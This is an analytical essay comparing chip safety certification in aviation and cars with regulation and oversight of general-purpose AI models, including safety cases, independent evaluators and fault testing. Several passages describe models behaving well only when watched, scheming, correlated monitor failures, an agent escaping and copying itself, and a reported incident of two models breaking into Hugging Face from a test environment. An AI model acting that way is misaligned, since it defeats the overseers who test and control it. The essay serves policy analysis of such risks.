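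Aviation has been more restrictive. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of SAE International and EUROCAE's joint draft standard, explains that certification has relied on people designing hardware and software that other people can understand, with code that traces to functional requirements. A trained model meets neither condition, so the draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes DAL A and B. Those are the only levels at which elemental analysis applies to custom chips, so the exclusion keeps machine learning out of the functions where the lack of useful code coverage would matter most.

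The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 is now targeting 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is due in June 2027.

EASA is writing its own rules and published its first proposal in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and EASA had not yet responded in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that developers may find it hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully in requirements. It wants evidence of how they chose and labelled the data, how the model performs on new data, and how they will notice if performance declines in service.

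| For a conventional chip | For a machine-learning component |
|---|---|
| Complete requirements | Defined operating conditions, with a minimum performance in them |
| Links from requirements to the design | Links from requirements to training and test data |
| Code coverage | Tests on separate data that represent the operating conditions |
| New evidence after a design change | New approval after any change to the model |

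Every row in the second column depends on knowing what the component is for. A road classifier has one purpose, and engineers can list the road, weather and lighting conditions it will operate in. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer medical questions or carry out tasks on the internet, and their developers don't know most of the uses in advance.

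### Who can stop a general-purpose model

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers must document their models, and developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

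The European Commission's AI Office can step in after a model's release. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk. In serious cases it can ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the office will try technical discussions with the company first.

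Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models. The office has limited capacity, with 36 people in its evaluation unit according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

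The EU AI Act requires checks before sale for AI used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, although the developer can often do them itself. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

U.S. state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, takes a similar approach, and neither law requires government approval before a model's release.

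Proposals in Congress differ widely. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, Reason magazine reported in November. In October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating. The Next Web reported that under this draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

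Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily admitted outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

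| | Who checks | When | Who can block or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft chip, DAL A to C | Developer, FAA delegates and the authority | From the first plan to approval | The aviation authority |
| Car chip | Developer, customer and hired assessors | During development | The customer, or an authority that approves the vehicle |
| General-purpose model in the EU | Developer; the AI Office can demand access | Mostly after release | The AI Office, once the model is on the market |
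| Model under the California and New York laws | Developer | At release, and after incidents | Nobody outside the company under these laws, except a court |
| Model under Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | Under the bill's testing rules | A court, if the government proves imminent catastrophic risk |
| Model with embedded evaluators | Evaluators inside the company | During development and use | The company |

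An aircraft manufacturer has to persuade the authority that its product is safe, so the aircraft stays on the ground if testing can't settle the matter. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court that a model is dangerous, so a model would go on sale even if testing were inconclusive.

### Safety cases and their critics

The practice borrowed most directly from older industries is the safety case, a structured argument that carmakers prepare under ISO 26262. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has studied them since 2024.

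Suppose a company claims that its model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, citing tests set by experts, or that its safeguards block dangerous answers, citing attempts by hired testers to get round them. A reviewer can challenge each step of either argument. For example, the testers may have had only a week, or the model may have had knowledge that its test answers did not show.

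In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering and law at the University of York, object mainly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. The developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

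One method for reducing the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons starts with the training data. The developer first considers removing the dangerous information, but cannot remove all of it from such a large collection. The developer then trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and adds further training for requests that still get through. At each stage, the developer records what risk remains, who accepts it, and whether the remedy has caused new problems. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter users.

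An incident in July 2026 supports the emphasis that ISO 26262 and DO-254 place on development. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment without being told to. A check that applies only when a company releases a model to customers could miss this kind of failure.

Development records can replace less testing for AI systems than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers have decades of evidence about which design decisions prevent which failures. An AI developer can document that it filtered the training data, but it usually has to test the finished model to find out how much difference the filtering made. The records are still useful because a reviewer can see which remedies the developer tried and which it rejected as too expensive.

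Other critics doubt safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also cite Bowen and colleagues, who worry that a company can stop testing once it has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe safety cases done badly, which safety engineers call "paper safety". In a proper safety case, developers gather evidence throughout development and keep revising the case after release.

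That reply supports using the method more than it supports requiring it. A company with a launch date and a close competitor has a strong incentive to produce the bad version. One remedy is to have someone else write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak reason against using both. An engineer whose job is to show that a model is unsafe will look for evidence that the model's developers have little reason to seek.

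### Rigour and requirements

Both chip standards require more work when a failure could do more harm, and AI companies have begun to do something similar. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues see these levels as a possible counterpart to ISO 26262's ASILs, though ASILs come from an industry standard and each AI company writes its own levels.

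The timing also differs. A steering chip has its ASIL before anyone designs it, so the level can determine how engineers develop it. An AI company often learns what a model can do only after training it, so a level based on those capabilities can determine how the company guards and releases the model, but not how it was trained.

A general-purpose model also has no single consequence to rate, since the same model might draft a birthday message or control laboratory equipment. Rating each model by its most dangerous possible use, as ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its worst situation, would put nearly all of them at the strictest level. Regulators could instead rate each deployment, requiring more evidence for a model with access to a power grid than for one that answers questions about train times. This works only while the company controls access, because anyone who downloads the weights can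 connect the model to any system they like.

Tracing is partly useful for AI systems too. A table that links each hazard to a safeguard, a test and a result would expose missing entries, as it did for the heartbeat monitor. If a company lists "the model hides its abilities during testing" as a hazard but leaves the test column blank, a reviewer can see the gap. But the table can't show that the list of hazards is complete. Feakins and colleagues consider setting detailed safety requirements one of the hardest problems, because general-purpose AI has no established standards from which to derive them.

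Some useful requirements are narrow enough to test. "The model must not cause harm" is too vague, but "the agent must not use a password that the user did not give it" can be clearly passed or failed. A regulator could require several hundred rules like this for AI agents, but they would cover only the misbehaviour that someone had thought of, which was also the limit of the Qantas filter.

### Reviewers and safeguards that fail together

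Independent review doesn't require a complete specification, so it applies to AI systems better than most of the chip verification process does. Reviewers need access to the model, the test records and the people who did the work. METR's staff at Anthropic seem well placed to get all three. They resemble the engineers who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf while working for the manufacturer, except that METR employs them and they have no authority from the state. A company can also end voluntary access more easily than access required by law when the findings become inconvenient.

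Independent safeguards are harder to find for AI systems than for chips. AI companies often use one model to monitor another and flag dangerous actions. A second monitor adds little if both miss the same dangerous actions, just as splitting an ASIL requirement between two elements adds little if the same fault can disable both. Two AI models may share most of their training data and methods even when they come from different companies, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how often they will make the same mistake.

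Other kinds of protection are less likely to fail for the same reason as the model. A limit on which computers an agent can reach does not depend on any model's judgement, and neither does a rule that a person must approve large payments. A tired person may approve everything, but that failure would have a different cause from the model's error.

### Testing with deliberate faults

Chip engineers can inject a random sample from a list of possible faults and weight the results by even rough failure rates. AI developers have no comparable list or rates. If a monitor catches 990 of 1,000 harmful actions that testers devised, its catch rate is 99% for those actions, but it could be far lower for actions the testers didn't think of.

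Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% on the tests used. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't give a rate of scheming per million ordinary conversations, so it can't be used the way a FIT figure is used in a car's safety calculation.

A model, unlike a broken transistor, may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it behaves well only because it suspects that someone is watching, even a very large number of tests will give the wrong result.

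In a simulator test of the 737 MAX, the FAA assumed an unlikely fault had occurred and checked whether pilots could recover. This suggests a better use of deliberate faults. An AI developer can likewise assume that an agent is trying to steal passwords, instruct it to try as hard as it can, and check whether the access limits and monitors stop it. The developer doesn't need to estimate how often a model would do this unprompted. However, the test's value depends on the strength of the attack, and a weak model told to misbehave may reveal little about a stronger one, so testers need to repeat the test with each more capable model.

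### Changes and reports from the field

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to have any modified AI system approved again before it returns to service. Chip engineers can limit the repeat work by analysing what a change affects. Further training can alter millions of a model's weights, and developers have no comparable analysis to show that improving its French, for example, hasn't changed what it refuses to do. The A320's software update suggests that a lot can depend on a change that looks routine.

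The safest course is to rerun every test on each new version of a model. Automated tests are quick to repeat, since a computer can put 100,000 questions to a model overnight. Expert testing is slower. If a company replaces its model every four months and an outside review takes two, the review lasts half as long as the model stays current. Reviewers can work on one model while engineers train the next, which can keep delays from adding up, but each model would still reach customers two months later than it could have. A regulator could shorten the wait by agreeing beforehand which small changes need only the automated tests.

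Field reports could be better for AI than for car chips. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what it did, whereas an airbag chip may fail in a crash and leave no record. At a million conversations a day, 90 days without a particular failure would show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about one in 30 million conversations. An aircraft fleet would need decades to collect as many flights. This estimate holds only if someone notices every failure, and the count starts again with the next model. The estimate is also of little use against a determined attacker, who may need only one successful conversation.

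Authorities also have to receive reports of serious failures. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes an association of small technology companies that called Europe's response to the intrusion "silent". Aviation authorities investigate near misses whether or not anyone complains, and AI regulators could do the same if companies had to report serious failures in internal tests.

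### The case for and against a mandate

The best argument for mandatory checks is that developers overlook their own mistakes. FAA pilots disproved Boeing's assumption about how crews would handle a processor fault, but only an accident revealed the gap in Airbus's filter. AI companies work faster and know less about how their products work internally, so they probably overlook more.

Competition is another reason to make the checks mandatory. A company that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the law requires the same tests of everyone, a careful company no longer has this disadvantage. This works only where the law applies, so a developer in another country may still release two months sooner.

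Opponents of mandatory checks can point to the time that safety work and re-approval add to chip projects. A similar rule for AI could delay a model that is safer than the one it replaces. It would also be harder for a start-up to meet than for a company with a large legal department.

Box-ticking is also a serious danger. If the law specifies a test, companies will train and tune their models to pass it, much as engineers can tune a self-test to the faults they sampled. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are meant to adapt to the system and its use. But a flexible rule makes it easier for a company to talk the regulator into approving its model. Keeping some of the tests secret and changing them for each model would help with both problems.

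After more than 20 years of DO-254, nobody has measured how many failures it prevents. This lack of evidence is a reason against copying the full process, with its thousands of records, for a technology it does not fit. It is a weaker objection to independent access and worst-case tests, because these can produce specific findings that engineers can check for themselves. A law could start with those two and require companies to report what each check found and what it cost, so that the legislature can later drop checks that find nothing.

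### Failures that cannot be undone

Both chip regimes rely heavily on correcting mistakes after release, as Airbus and Tesla did by changing software. AI companies can act even faster when a model runs on their own servers, because they can switch it off or restore the previous version within hours. That is probably enough for a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

A recall helps much less once a model's weights are public, because the AI Office can order one but cannot delete copies from computers around the world. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon after a model has explained them. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control might copy itself elsewhere before the developer notices.

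Frequent replacement also weakens the kind of learning that Downer describes in aviation, where new airliners closely resemble old ones. A new AI model may share its predecessor's name and most of its design, yet it can have abilities that no earlier model had. If earlier models could not plan a cyberattack, their years of harmless service provide little evidence that the first model able to plan one will also be harmless.

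The usual risk calculation, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity, also fails for AI systems that might end humanity. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of that harm appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. British safety law requires companies to reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No effort is disproportionate when the risk is infinite, so a company that applied the calculation literally could never release anything.

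Aviation's ban on catastrophic single faults does not require the calculation. For AI, a regulator could similarly require that no single failure, whether of the model's training, a monitor or an employee, be enough to cause irreversible harm. The developer would have to show this by assuming each failure in turn and testing what happens. It would have to do this before release and, for the most capable models, before using them inside the company. The rule would not cover safeguards failing together, so the developer would also have to test the most likely combinations of failures.

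A company could then release the model in stages, first to a few hundred known users with strict limits on what the model can do, and later to the public through its own servers. It would publish the weights last, if at all, because that is the only step it can't reverse.
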